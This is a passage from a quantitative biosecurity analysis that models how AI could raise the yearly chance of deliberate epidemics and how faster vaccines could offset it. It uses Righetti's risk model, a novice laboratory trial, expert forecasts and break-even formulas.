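(His summary tables label O as the share of people the authorities would catch or stop, but he uses it as the share who would succeed. One of them also gives 33% instead of 26%, which barely changes the result.)

The three groups together carry out 0.0081 attacks per year, or about one every 120 years. Righetti puts E at 20%, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.16%. He also runs the model 100,000 times with inputs drawn from ranges instead of single values, and reports a chance of 0.15%, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%.

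Biology PhDs account for three quarters of the attacks, although they make up fewer than one in a thousand of the people in the table. An AI system that helps only novices therefore affects a quarter of the baseline risk, and it would have to help them a great deal to change the total much.

The success rate in a trial can't simply replace L, because many attackers would give up sooner than trial participants. Righetti estimates that 32% of the people who put a month's work into an attack would continue for three months, and 8% for a year. He lowers L to allow for this.

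### What AI changes in the model

In Righetti's main scenario, a randomised trial finds that AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who can complete a demanding virology task within three months. A panel of judges also rates the attack plans that graduates produce with AI as satisfactory. The number of people capable of an attack then rises from 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1.0%. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, assuming nobody adds safeguards.

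The laboratory trial would measure only one of the changes behind this increase. The next table adds the changes one at a time, using the single values from the model.

| Change to the inputs | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16% |
| L rises from 1% to 11% for science graduates | 0.47% |
| L also rises from 20% to 40% for PhDs and from 0.1% to 1% for other people | 0.69% |
| R also doubles for science graduates and other people | 1.14% |

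About a third of the increase comes from the trial result. Nearly half comes from the assumption that people become twice as likely to try when AI improves their odds, which is plausible but which no laboratory trial could measure. The judges' ratings add nothing to the total, because Righetti leaves O unchanged. He assumes that AI's help with planning is offset by the lower average ability of people who become capable only with AI, compared with those who were already capable.

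The effects of changes to L and R also multiply. In Righetti's simulations, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the graduates' laboratory success rate rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their R rises to one per million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000. An analyst who enters a trial result without also adjusting motivation could therefore miss much of the risk.

Six specialists and five "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting, reviewed the model and gave their own estimates.

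| | Chance of an epidemic, baseline | With AI | Deaths per year, baseline | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% | 1.05% | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| Median of all 11 reviewers | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Median of the 6 specialists | 0.2% | 0.6% | 5,000 | 7,000 |

The increase in deaths is 12,000, 6,000 or 2,000 a year, depending on the row. The specialists' medians look inconsistent because the chance of an epidemic triples while deaths rise by only 40%. This can happen because each median comes from a separate set of answers, and a different specialist may give the middle answer to each question. Calculating each reviewer's increase first and then taking the median is safer than subtracting one median from another.

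The reviewers are only a partial check on Righetti's estimates, because they read a draft with his reasoning before they gave their own numbers. Even so, some of their 90% ranges for the same input didn't overlap. The ranges also widened with each step of the calculation, from about a factor of ten for the number of capable people to a hundred for the chance of an epidemic and a thousand for expected deaths.

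In a second scenario, outbreaks are also more severe because AI or another technology helps attackers find a pathogen that experts consider comparable to COVID-19. Righetti raises E from 20% to 30% and D from 2.5 million deaths to 10 million. Compared with the first scenario, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000. The specialists' median is higher, at 68,000. Most of the extra deaths come from severity, so an assessment that counted only attacks would miss them.

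### Why 0.15% of 2.5 million is not 2,000

Multiplying Righetti's 0.15% by his 2.5 million deaths per epidemic gives 3,750 expected deaths a year, but he reports 2,000. He doesn't explain the difference, which arises because the 2,000 and the 0.15% are medians from his simulation, while the 2.5 million is a mean.

The distinction matters because his range for D is so wide, from 0.1 million to 10 million deaths. He uses a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. If 90% of the values lie between a and b, then

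$$\text{median} = \sqrt{ab}, \qquad \text{mean} = \text{median} \times e^{\sigma^2/2}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{\ln(b/a)}{3.29}$$

For a range of 0.1 to 10 million deaths, the median is 1 million and the mean is 2.7 million, close to Righetti's 2.5 million. The mean is higher because a few of the simulated epidemics are very large. Multiplying 0.15% by the median gives 1,500, and rounding and the shape of the other inputs could explain the remaining gap to 2,000.

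His other results show the same pattern. In the main scenario, 1.05% of 2.5 million is 26,250, nearly twice the reported 14,000. The scenario with more severe outbreaks uses a wider range for D, from 0.1 to 100 million. In that scenario, 1.3% of 10 million is 130,000, 2.5 times the reported 52,000.

A net estimate needs expected deaths, which are a mean, so the medians are too low. If the simulated results are roughly lognormal, Righetti's medians and ranges imply means of about 8,000 deaths a year at baseline and 58,000 in the main scenario. AI then adds about 50,000 deaths a year, compared with 12,000 using the medians. These means are rough because they depend heavily on the few worst simulated cases, which have the least evidence behind them. The break-even point depends on the ratio of scenario deaths to baseline deaths, which is about seven using either means or medians.

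An analyst can compare AI scenarios using either medians or means, but shouldn't subtract the mean number of deaths that defensive uplift prevents from the median number that offensive uplift adds, because that would make defence look better than it is.

### Defences already inside the death toll

In his appendix on deaths per epidemic, Righetti takes D from the death tolls of past epidemics, which already reflect whatever defences people had at the time. He doesn't specify when an outbreak is detected or when a vaccine becomes available.

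Righetti draws on three studies. Marani and colleagues cover epidemics since 1600, and their data imply an average of 2.2 million deaths a year while an epidemic lasts. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan use modern data and remove the most extreme cases, which gives 1.5 million a year. Righetti assumes that an epidemic lasts two years, so he doubles both figures to get deaths per epidemic. Fan and colleagues study the influenza pandemics of the twentieth century and arrive at about 20 million deaths per event. Apart from Fan and colleagues' figure, most estimates lie between 1 and 4.5 million deaths, but they depend strongly on the largest epidemics and fall to between 0.4 and 1.1 million without those that kill more than 100 million people.

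These death tolls occurred under very different levels of defence. People in the seventeenth century had no vaccines, while vaccines prevented many of the deaths that COVID-19 would otherwise have caused. The figure of 2.5 million therefore doesn't represent the toll of an outbreak with no defences or of one with today's defences.

Combining this figure with a reduction from an outbreak model can count the existing vaccine twice. Suppose the model projects 4 million deaths with no vaccine, 2.5 million with a vaccine developed at today's speed, and 2 million with a vaccine developed faster using AI. AI has cut deaths by 20%, from 2.5 to 2 million. An analyst who compared the AI case with no vaccine would find a cut of 50%, apply it to Righetti's 2.5 million, and get 1.25 million deaths instead of 2 million. This estimate is too low because the historical death toll behind Righetti's figure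 already reflects the existing vaccine.

E has the same problem. Righetti gets his 20% for E by multiplying three rough probabilities: a 40% chance that known pathogens include one capable of causing an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker identifies it, and an 80% chance that it then takes off. The product is 16%, which he rounds up. The 80% already allows for quarantines and other measures that might stop the outbreak early. A stochastic outbreak model also simulates early containment, so combining it with all of E would count containment twice. The analyst should keep only the 40% and the 50%, which multiply to 20%, and use the outbreak model to estimate how often an outbreak takes off.

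The 10,000-death threshold can also hide part of the benefit of better defences. Suppose two epidemics are equally likely, one with 20,000 deaths and one with 2 million, for an average of 1.01 million. Better defences then cut both death tolls by 60%. The smaller outbreak now kills 8,000 people and no longer counts as an epidemic. The average death toll per epidemic is now 800,000, only 21% lower than before. The rest of the benefit comes from epidemics being half as frequent, so an analyst who updated D but not E would miss most of it.

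The reviewers' answers have a similar problem. One pointed out that developers could make a vaccine even faster if they knew the pathogen's genetic sequence from the start. Another asked how a virus like the one behind COVID-19 could kill 2.5 times as many people when the world would presumably respond in proportion. Both had some future defence in mind when they estimated deaths, but other reviewers may not have.

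The cleanest solution is to take only the frequency of releases from Righetti's model and calculate deaths with the outbreak model, where detection and vaccine dates are explicit. The historical average of 2.5 million deaths can then serve as a check. If the outbreak model gives 50 million deaths for a typical attack under today's defences, the analyst has to explain why such an attack would kill twenty times as many people as the average.

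### What novices achieved in a laboratory

The best direct evidence on L comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In this trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks modelled on virology work. All had the internet, and half also had the leading LLMs of mid-2025, with safety classifiers switched off. They received no protocols or guidance.

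In the LLM group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. A difference this small could easily be due to chance. So few people finished that the trial could not have detected a moderate effect in either direction. A simple calculation from these counts gives a range for the effect of LLMs on the completion rate, from a loss of about 10 percentage points to a gain of about 7.

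Other results were more favourable to the LLM group. It had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, and a larger share of its members reached each step for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In a post hoc analysis, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that LLMs raise the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The interval is consistent with no effect, but it makes an increase of more than about 2.6 times unlikely for these models. The trial lasted only eight weeks, and participants who had got further might have finished with more time.

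To convert the result into a yearly probability, an analyst can multiply L by 1.42 for science graduates and other people and leave it unchanged for PhDs, whom the trial didn't test. The chance of an epidemic then rises from 0.16% to 0.18%, or to 0.15% and 0.23% at the ends of the interval. If PhDs gained as much as novices, the central estimate would also be 0.23%. So even at the upper end of the interval, novices' gains in the laboratory add far less risk than Righetti's scenario, provided that people are no more likely to try.

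This calculation uses the ratio between the two groups' success rates because the LLM group did 1.4 percentage points worse, and subtracting that from a baseline of 1% would give a negative success rate. The choice also matters for positive results. If a future trial found that AI raised success from 6.6% to 16.6%, adding the gain of 10 percentage points would raise L for graduates from 1% to 11% and the yearly chance of an epidemic to 0.47%. Multiplying by the ratio of 2.5 would raise L to only 2.5% and the chance to 0.21%. Righetti's scenario uses the difference. The ratio seems more natural if the people who fail in real life do so for reasons AI can't fix, such as giving up, while the difference is better if AI removes the main obstacle for a fixed share of people. A trial that recorded why participants failed would help an analyst choose.

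The trial ended in August 2025, so its result applies to models more than a year old. Participants received only four hours of LLM training, so the result also doesn't show how well practised users would do. Experts convened by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that uncertain biological data and the role of hands-on skill make it hard to set credible baselines. In this trial, the internet group's 6.6% success rate is more than six times Righetti's 1% for science graduates, partly because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a fixed schedule.

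### Forecasts before and after safeguards

Experts can also estimate the yearly probability directly, without a chain of inputs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters. Respondents estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first without conditions and then assuming various AI capabilities and safeguards.

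| Condition | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards include measures against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) and a legal requirement for companies that make synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The experts estimated that these would cut the increase over the baseline from 0.95 percentage points to 0.1, removing about nine tenths of the added risk. An analyst therefore has to know whether an offensive estimate assumes safeguards. Righetti's main scenario assumes no new ones, and the laboratory trial used models without safety classifiers, so both describe what models could do without strong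 safeguards.

The 0.4% is a forecast of how well safeguards would work, not a measurement. The package also requires developers to keep the weights of frontier models private. If similarly capable models were openly available, attackers could use those to avoid the safeguards on closed models, and only the screening of DNA orders would remain.

The survey counts epidemics from any human cause, including states, larger groups and laboratory accidents, so its baseline of 0.3% should be higher than Righetti's 0.15%. The different death thresholds matter less than they seem to, because 95% of epidemics in Righetti's distribution for D kill more than 100,000 people.

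The conditional forecasts are harder to interpret. A system that enables half of non-experts to do the laboratory work is surely more dangerous than one that does well on a test, yet its median estimate is lower (1.25% against 1.5%). Small differences between these medians are probably noise. A conditional forecast can also reflect more than the effect of the capability itself. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. When asked to imagine this happening by early 2026, they may have concluded that AI in general was advancing faster than they had thought, and raised their estimates partly for that reason.

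OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the virologists on the test by April 2025. That doesn't necessarily mean the risk is now 1.5%, because the experts might change their estimate of what the test implies when they see that a model can pass it while novices with similar models still struggle in a laboratory. But their forecasts of AI progress were years too slow, which is a reason not to rely on their estimates of when more dangerous capabilities will arrive.

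The survey, the model and the laboratory trial are not independent. Righetti is an author of the full survey study by Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) and a senior author of the trial. He also used the survey's answers to inform several of his model's inputs, and the Forecasting Research Institute recommended the superforecasters who reviewed the model. The baselines of 0.1%, 0.15% and 0.3% therefore support one another less than three independent estimates would.

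### Why frequency estimates differ by orders of magnitude

The least certain input in Righetti's model is R, the chance that a capable person tries. He estimates it for science graduates in several ways.

| Method | Attempts per million people per year |
|---|---|
| Number of people with extreme beliefs, times the share who act on such beliefs | at least 0.00002 to 0.01 |
| Past attempts to use unconventional weapons | about 0.01 |
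| Rates of other rare violence, such as attempts to assassinate US presidents | about 0.1 |
| Survey of experts and forecasters | at most 0.01 to 100 |

The highest estimate is five million times the lowest. Righetti settles on 0.03, with a range of 0.003 to 0.3, and suspects that the people who gave the highest answers misread the question. R multiplies everything else, so if it is ten times too low for every group, the estimated number of attacks is also ten times too low.

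More data would be of limited help, because public records can miss most attempts. They include about one incident involving the poison ricin every three years in the United States, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it. The absence of past epidemics from biological attacks is also consistent with a wide range of yearly probabilities. If the yearly chance of such an epidemic were 0.15%, the probability of fifty years without one would be 93%. That probability would be 99% if the yearly chance were ten times lower, and 47% if it were ten times higher.

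Researchers have had a similar dispute about laboratory accidents, whose risk can be estimated without guessing at anyone's motives. In 2014, Lipsitch and Inglesby published a quantitative risk assessment of experiments that could make pathogens more dangerous. In 2015, Fouchier and Klotz each wrote about the risk of accidents, and Righetti cites the two as an example of experts who use similar models but reach vastly different conclusions.

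Suppose two analysts both multiply the yearly chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected by the chance that the infection spreads outside. One uses the average accident record of many laboratories and gets 1 in 500 for infection and 1 in 10 for spread, or one escape in 5,000 laboratory-years. The other studies a single well-run laboratory and reduces both numbers tenfold for its extra precautions, which gives one escape in 500,000 laboratory-years. Each tenfold reduction may look reasonable, but together they lower the estimate a hundredfold. If the precautions can fail for the same reason, such as a careless worker, the second analyst has also overestimated how much they reduce the risk together. Righetti's chain has five factors before the number of deaths. If each were off by a factor of three in the same direction, the result would be off by a factor of 243.

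Estimates can also be too low. In his instructions, Righetti warned reviewers that this often happens when people estimate a long chain of steps. They may forget that someone who has succeeded at one hard step is probably more capable than average at the next. He therefore asked for a final estimate that could differ from the product of the inputs.

The US National Academies raised a more basic objection in 2008, when they reviewed the Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism risk assessment and called for changes to it. The assessment used methods developed for engineered systems, whose parts fail at measurable rates. Terrorists choose how to attack and can change their plans in response to defences, so a fixed probability describes their behaviour poorly.

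This objection applies to any model that holds R constant while AI changes the other inputs. Righetti partly answers it by doubling R in his main scenario, but he doesn't let R change in response to what defenders do. Some attackers might lose interest in causing an epidemic if they expected a vaccine within 100 days, so faster vaccines could reduce the number of attacks as well as the deaths in each one. Others might look for a pathogen that existing vaccines can't stop. An analyst can test both possibilities by lowering R in one run and raising D in another, but there is little evidence on how large either change should be.

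## Combine both sides into one figure

Let a be the expected number of deliberate epidemics per year without AI, and n the number of natural ones. Offensive uplift multiplies a by u. An epidemic kills M people on average under today's defences and M′ people with defensive uplift. The net change in expected deaths per year is then

$$\Delta = (u a + n)\,M' - (a + n)\,M$$

A negative result means fewer deaths. The two kinds of uplift cancel out when

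$$\frac{M'}{M} = \frac{a+n}{u a+n}$$

It is often easier to work with f, the share of deaths per epidemic that defensive uplift prevents, which equals 1 − M′/M. At the break-even point,

$$f = \frac{(u-1)\,a}{u a+n}$$

This fraction is the number of epidemics that AI adds each year divided by the total number of epidemics each year in a world with AI. If AI causes one in three epidemics, better defences have to save one in three of the people who would otherwise die.

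M drops out of the break-even point, so an analyst can work out the sign without knowing how deadly the average epidemic is. This relies on the simplifying assumption that natural and deliberate epidemics kill the same number of people on average. The formula also assumes that defenders don't change how many epidemics occur. If earlier detection stopped a tenth of them while they were still small, the analyst would multiply M′ by 0.9.

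### A worked example

In Righetti's main scenario, a is 0.15% per year and u is 7. If an analyst counts only attacks, n is zero, and deaths per epidemic must fall by six sevenths, or 86%, to break even. Barnsley and colleagues estimate that the 100 Days Mission would have cut COVID-19 deaths by 57%. If the same cut applied to attacks, each would kill 43% as many people, but with seven times as many attacks, total deaths would still triple.

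Including natural epidemics changes the result because better defences reduce deaths in all epidemics, while AI adds only to the attacks. The next table uses an illustrative n of 2% per year and Righetti's average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic.

| | Epidemics per century | Deaths per epidemic | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.15 | 2.5 million | 53,750 |
| Offensive uplift only | 3.05 | 2.5 million | 76,250 |
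| Both, with deaths per epidemic down 57% | 3.05 | 1.08 million | 32,800 |
| Both, with deaths per epidemic down 14% | 3.05 | 2.14 million | 65,400 |

The break-even point is now a fall of about 30%. A fall of 57% leaves total deaths 39% lower than without AI, but a quarter of that fall (14%) leaves them 22% higher.

The 57% is the effect of the whole 100 Days Mission, and AI may supply only part of it, because the Mission also needs faster trials, willing regulators and factories that start early. In this example, AI would have to supply just over half of that effect to break even. If governments reopened early, as in Barnsley and colleagues' Target scenario, the Mission would prevent only 39% of deaths, and AI would have to supply three quarters of that. The quarter in the table is a round number, not an estimate. An analyst who has a figure for the days AI saves should run the outbreak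 model with it, because the benefit is rarely proportional to the days saved.

The multiplier of 7 is an average over very different groups. Righetti's inputs imply that AI multiplies the number of attacks by 2 for biology PhDs, 22 for science graduates and 20 for other people. If safeguards removed the uplift for everyone except the PhDs, u would fall from 7 to 1.7 and the break-even point from 30% to 5%.

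The figure of 7 also describes a hypothetical future system. For the models of mid-2025, the laboratory trial with novices suggests a u of about 1.1. No one has measured how many days these models save defenders, so the main estimate uses an f of zero. These values give about 400 more deaths a year, which a fall of less than 1% in deaths per epidemic would cancel. Accounting only for the trial's uncertainty interval, the estimate ranges from 250 fewer deaths a year to 1,600 more.

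### How often natural pandemics happen

A sourced value for n has to come from a long record because severe pandemics are rare. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), Marani, Katul and colleagues compiled 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, 182 of which had known death tolls. They measured intensity as deaths per year divided by the world's population, and fitted a curve to the chance that an epidemic exceeds a given intensity. They then combined this curve with the number of epidemics that began each year from 2000 to 2019.

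| Natural epidemics at least as intense as | Average interval | n | Break-even fall | Change in total deaths if deaths per epidemic fall 57% | Change if they fall 14% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 59 years | 1.7% | 33% | −36% | +27% |
| COVID-19 without restrictions | 209 years | 0.48% | 59% | +5% | +109% |
| The 1918 influenza | 400 years | 0.25% | 69% | +40% | +179% |

(The intervals are Marani and colleagues' estimates. The other columns apply the net formula to them, with a at 0.15% and u at 7.)

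The 1.7% is close to the illustrative 2%, and Duke-NUS's *Large pandemics are statistically more likely than we thought* rounds it to 2%. That article also gives a 38% chance of living through such a pandemic, but in the study, 38% is the chance of living through the 209-year event in a 100-year lifetime. The same calculation gives 82% for the 59-year event. An analyst who worked back from the 38% would get an n less than a third as large, which would turn the 57% case from a benefit into a small harm.

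All three intervals come from the same curve and differ only in how bad an epidemic has to be to count. The record leaves out epidemics that vaccines or effective treatments ended, so the curve describes a world with weaker defences than today's. An epidemic that would have matched COVID-19's death rate if it had struck in 1850 would probably kill fewer people now. The 209-year figure is meant to correct for this. For that figure, Marani and colleagues assume that COVID-19 would have killed eight times as many people without restrictions, which is the upper end of what modelling found for some countries.

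The rate is also likely to change. Marani and colleagues estimate that environmental change could triple the yearly chance of extreme epidemics in the coming decades. With n at 5.1%, the break-even point would drop from 33% to 15%, and the higher epidemic risk would make AI's net effect look better.

Other published estimates of a and u can go through the same formula. With n at 1.7%, they give these break-even points:

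| Source of the offensive estimate | Without AI uplift | With AI uplift | Break-even fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% | 1.05% | 33% |
| Median of his 11 reviewers | 0.1% | 0.6% | 22% |
| Median of his 6 specialists | 0.2% | 0.6% | 17% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, novices can make influenza | 0.3% | 1.25% | 32% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.3% | 0.4% | 5% |

The gap between the forecasts with and without safeguards is larger than the disagreement among forecasters. If the experts are right about safeguards, defenders would need to prevent only one death in twenty to offset the added risk from AI.

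### Separate death tolls for attacks and natural epidemics

The table of intervals has a flaw, which is that it uses the same M in every row. Counting only the worst natural epidemics lowers n, but it also raises the number of people each one kills. The full formula keeps the two death tolls apart:

$$\Delta = u a M'_a + n M'_n - a M_a - n M_n$$

Here the subscript a marks attacks and n marks natural epidemics. If defensive uplift prevents the same share of deaths in both, the break-even point becomes

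$$f = \frac{(u-1)\,a}{u a + k n}, \qquad k = \frac{M_n}{M_a}$$

COVID-19 caused over 20 million excess deaths, eight times Righetti's average of 2.5 million for an attack, so k is 8 for a natural pandemic like it. If one such pandemic occurs every 209 years, natural epidemics cause about 96,000 expected deaths a year. Attacks cause 3,750 without AI and 26,250 with it. To break even, defenders have to offset the 22,500 extra deaths, which are 18% of the new total of about 122,000. With one shared M, the break-even point for the same interval was 59%.

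Pairing the 20 million deaths with the 59-year interval would lower the break-even point further, to 6%, but it would assume that every historical epidemic of COVID-19's measured intensity would still kill 20 million people under modern defences. The 18% figure is therefore safer. It leaves out smaller natural epidemics, which are far more common, although many of them end before a new vaccine could help.

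More severe attacks raise the break-even point instead. It rises from 18% to 56% in Righetti's scenario where attackers also get help finding a pathogen, which brings expected deaths from attacks to 130,000 a year.

Defences may also work less well against an engineered pathogen. In the main scenario, even if AI-assisted vaccines prevented no deaths in attacks, they could still offset the extra attacks by preventing 24% of deaths in natural pandemics. Total expected deaths would then be unchanged, but deaths from attacks would be seven times as high as before. A headline figure that covers both should therefore come with separate figures for attacks and natural pandemics.

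### How to carry the uncertainty through

So far every input has had a single value, although some are uncertain by a factor of ten or more in each direction. A net estimate can instead draw its inputs from ranges, as Righetti's simulation does, but this works best with two loops.

The outer loop draws the quantities that nobody knows well, such as how many days AI saves, how long people will tolerate restrictions, and the values of a, u and n. For each set of draws, the inner loop simulates many outbreaks with different pathogens and starting places. It runs every outbreak twice, with and without the improvements from AI. Averaging over the inner loop gives the death tolls for that set, and the net formula converts them into one value of Δ. After several thousand outer draws, the analyst has a distribution of Δ.

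Sharma's *Investing in Pandemic Prevention, Preparedness, and Response* describes a model that already covers much of the inner loop. It simulates influenza and coronavirus outbreaks in more than 200 countries and territories and builds a catalogue of hypothetical years, many of which contain no epidemic. For SARS-like viruses, vaccination starts between 120 and 600 days after the outbreak begins, depending on how well prepared a country is. For pandemic influenza, it starts on day 180 at the earliest, and in some simulations no vaccine becomes available. An analyst could represent defensive uplift by rerunning the simulations with earlier vaccination. Representing offensive uplift would take more work, because each event in the model begins with one person catching a virus from an animal, while a deliberate release could begin with many people in several cities.

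The outer loop should draw u and the days saved together. A model that is very good at biology probably helps both sides a lot, and a weak one helps neither much. Independent draws would often pair a strong assistant for attackers with a weak one for defenders, or the reverse, and would make the range of results too wide. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that work on defensive AI can speed up offensive capabilities. A scenario with more defensive development may therefore need a higher u as well.

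### Why the mean and the median can disagree

One uncertain input is enough to show the problem. Suppose that a has a lognormal distribution with a median of 0.15% and a 90% range about as wide as Righetti's (0.02% to 1.4%). The other inputs stay fixed, with u at 7, n at 1.7% and 2.5 million deaths per epidemic of either kind.

| Fall in deaths per epidemic | Median change in deaths per year | Mean change in deaths per year | Probability that AI does net harm |
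|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | −16,700 | −6,900 | 18% |
| 45% | −8,400 | +5,500 | 33% |
| 28% (half of 57%) | +2,900 | +22,500 | 57% |
| 14% (a quarter of 57%) | +12,700 | +37,100 | 81% |

With a 45% fall, AI has a two in three chance of reducing expected deaths. The median result is 8,400 fewer deaths a year, but the mean is 5,500 more, because in the remaining third of cases attacks are much more common than the median and the harm outweighs the benefit in the other two thirds. The mean of a is 0.35%, more than twice its median.

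A net estimate needs the mean, so calculating Δ from the median of each input, as in the worked example, can give Δ the wrong sign.

Uncertainty about how many people an epidemic kills has a similar effect. In Marani and colleagues' data, the chance that an epidemic exceeds a given intensity falls roughly as that intensity to the power of −0.71. Epidemics ten times as intense are therefore only about five times as rare, so each tenfold step up in intensity adds nearly twice as many expected deaths as the step before. Without an upper limit, these additions would keep growing and the distribution would have no finite mean. The world's population sets a limit, but the mean then depends heavily on where the analyst puts the cap. Raising the cap tenfold nearly doubles the mean and barely changes the median.

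Simulations of rare, very large outbreaks are also unstable. If 999 outbreaks in 1,000 kill one million people and the last one kills a billion, the median is one million deaths and the mean is about two million. A simulation of 1,000 outbreaks has a 37% chance of containing no billion-death outbreak, and would then give a mean of one million. The analyst can avoid this by deliberately simulating the largest outbreaks and weighting them by how rare they are. Running the same outbreaks with and without AI also helps, because chance then affects both sides of the comparison.

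The benefit of defensive uplift also has to be calculated from mean death tolls. If faster vaccines prevented 57% of deaths in the ordinary outbreaks but only 10% in the billion-death one, perhaps because it spread too fast for any vaccine, the mean death toll would fall by 33%, which is right at the break-even point for a 59-year interval. An analyst who looked at the typical outbreak would report 57%, far above break-even.

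### Reporting the probability of net harm

The probability that AI does net harm is the share of outer draws in which Δ is positive, meaning that AI increases expected deaths. It is not the share of simulated years in which AI increases deaths. With the 59-year interval and Righetti's scenario, about 97% of simulated years contain no epidemic even with AI, so that share would be very small even if AI greatly increased expected deaths.

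With one M for all epidemics, the condition for harm has a simple form. AI does net harm when

$$a > \frac{n f}{u(1-f)-1}$$

provided that the bottom of the fraction is positive. If it is zero or negative, defences have offset the whole increase in attacks and AI can't do net harm in this model. With f at 57%, u at 7 and n at 1.7%, the threshold is 0.48%. Two experts who disagree about a only need to ask which side of 0.48% it lies on.

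M doesn't appear in this condition, so the probability of harm can be easier to estimate than the size of the harm. It still depends on how likely the analyst thinks each value of f is. Giving falls of 57%, 28% and 14% a one-third chance each would produce a 52% probability of harm, while putting all the weight on the full Mission would produce 18%. Readers couldn't see that choice from a combined figure alone, so a report should first give the probability of harm for each value of f.

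It should also give the mean, the median and a 90% range for Δ, because a 33% probability of harm might sound reassuring in a case where expected deaths rise. It should state how much of the mean comes from epidemics above 100 million deaths, since readers who doubt that such epidemics are possible will want the mean without them.

### Earlier attempts to weigh both sides

A dispute over gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new abilities such as spreading more easily, led to a large official attempt to weigh the risks and benefits of biological work. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) commissioned the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to assess both, according to a draft report by the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB, 2016). NIH also ordered a separate ethical analysis.

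*Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) describes an eight-month study of modified influenza viruses and coronaviruses. Its three parts were a quantitative assessment of accidents, a "semi-quantitative" assessment of deliberate misuse, and an assessment of benefits. In an earlier progress update, Casagrande, Meyer and Berger (2015) told the board that each part needed its own data and methods.

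Gryphon measured the change in risk compared with research on unmodified viruses, just as uplift studies compare people with and without AI. This avoids blaming the new work for dangers that already existed, but choosing the comparator was still difficult. In a talk to the National Academies in February 2016, Casagrande listed data gaps and revisited whether the 1918 influenza strain was a suitable comparator. The choice also matters in AI assessments, because a model's uplift looks smaller compared with last year's model than with a search engine.

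The three-part design could not supply the inputs for a net formula. The accident assessment might provide a frequency and a death toll, but a semi-quantitative assessment of misuse doesn't give expected deaths that could be added to those from accidents, and the benefits would have to be expressed in the same unit before anyone could subtract them. The report's length also made it hard to review. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, had less than a month to comment on about a thousand pages and covered only the chapter on accidents. The net formula has five inputs, so a critic can change one and see within minutes how the result changes.

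*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023) puts both sides into one calculation, but for science as a whole. It compares the benefits of faster scientific progress with the harm from more frequent and deadly engineered pandemics. Leaving aside catastrophes that end civilisation, it finds that the benefits are greater if the new dangers raise annual mortality by less than roughly 0.15% of the world's population, or about 12 million deaths a year. This threshold is so high because the benefits counted go far beyond stopping epidemics. Righetti's 0.15% is a different quantity, the yearly chance of an epidemic. The choice of forecaster also matters a lot, since the domain experts' forecasts of annual mortality risk are 20 times those of the superforecasters.

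In cybersecurity, *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) comes closer to a paired estimate for AI. In its model, offensive AI brings in more attackers, and defensive AI raises the rates at which defenders find and patch vulnerabilities. Each side has its own multiplier, which equals 1 without AI, and the model outputs the expected number of exploits. An outbreak model could use the same structure, with the days saved replacing the patching rate.

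Some work compares offence and defence in biology without calculating a net figure. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, published in August 2025 by Casey Aveggio and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, concludes that biology currently favours the attacker. Even if that is true, AI could still lower total deaths if it prevented enough of them in natural epidemics.

A limited search found no published study that runs paired estimates of AI's offensive and defensive uplift through one outbreak model. Righetti's multiplier of 7 and the Mission's 57% are not such a pair, because the multiplier describes a hypothetical AI system and the 57% describes a vaccine programme that could succeed or fail without one.

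## Test the assumptions that can reverse the result

The net formula is easier to test when it keeps attacks and natural epidemics apart. Let f_a be the share of deaths that defensive uplift prevents in attacks, and f_n the share it prevents in natural epidemics. Let s be the deadliness of an average AI-assisted attack compared with an attack today, before counting any defensive uplift. Then

$$\Delta = a M_a\left[u\,s\,(1-f_a) - 1\right] - n M_n f_n$$

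The part with the bracket is the change in deaths from attacks, and the last term is the number of lives saved in natural epidemics.

The base case is the earlier example of a sevenfold rise in attacks, with a at 0.15%, n at 1.7%, 2.5 million deaths per epidemic of either kind, s at 1, and defences that prevent 57% of deaths everywhere. Each year, deaths from attacks rise by about 7,500 and deaths from natural epidemics fall by 24,200, so 16,700 fewer people die. This case is generous to AI because it attributes the whole effect of the 100 Days Mission to it. The next table changes one input at a time.

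| Input | Base case | Point where AI starts to do net harm |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the number of attacks (u) | 7-fold | 17-fold |
| Deadliness of AI-assisted attacks (s) | 1 | 2.5 |
| Share of deaths prevented in attacks (f_a) | 57% | None: even at 0%, total deaths fall by 1,700 a year |
| Share prevented in natural epidemics (f_n) | 57% | 18% |
| Share prevented in all epidemics | 57% | 33% |

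### Attackers who choose what defenders handle badly

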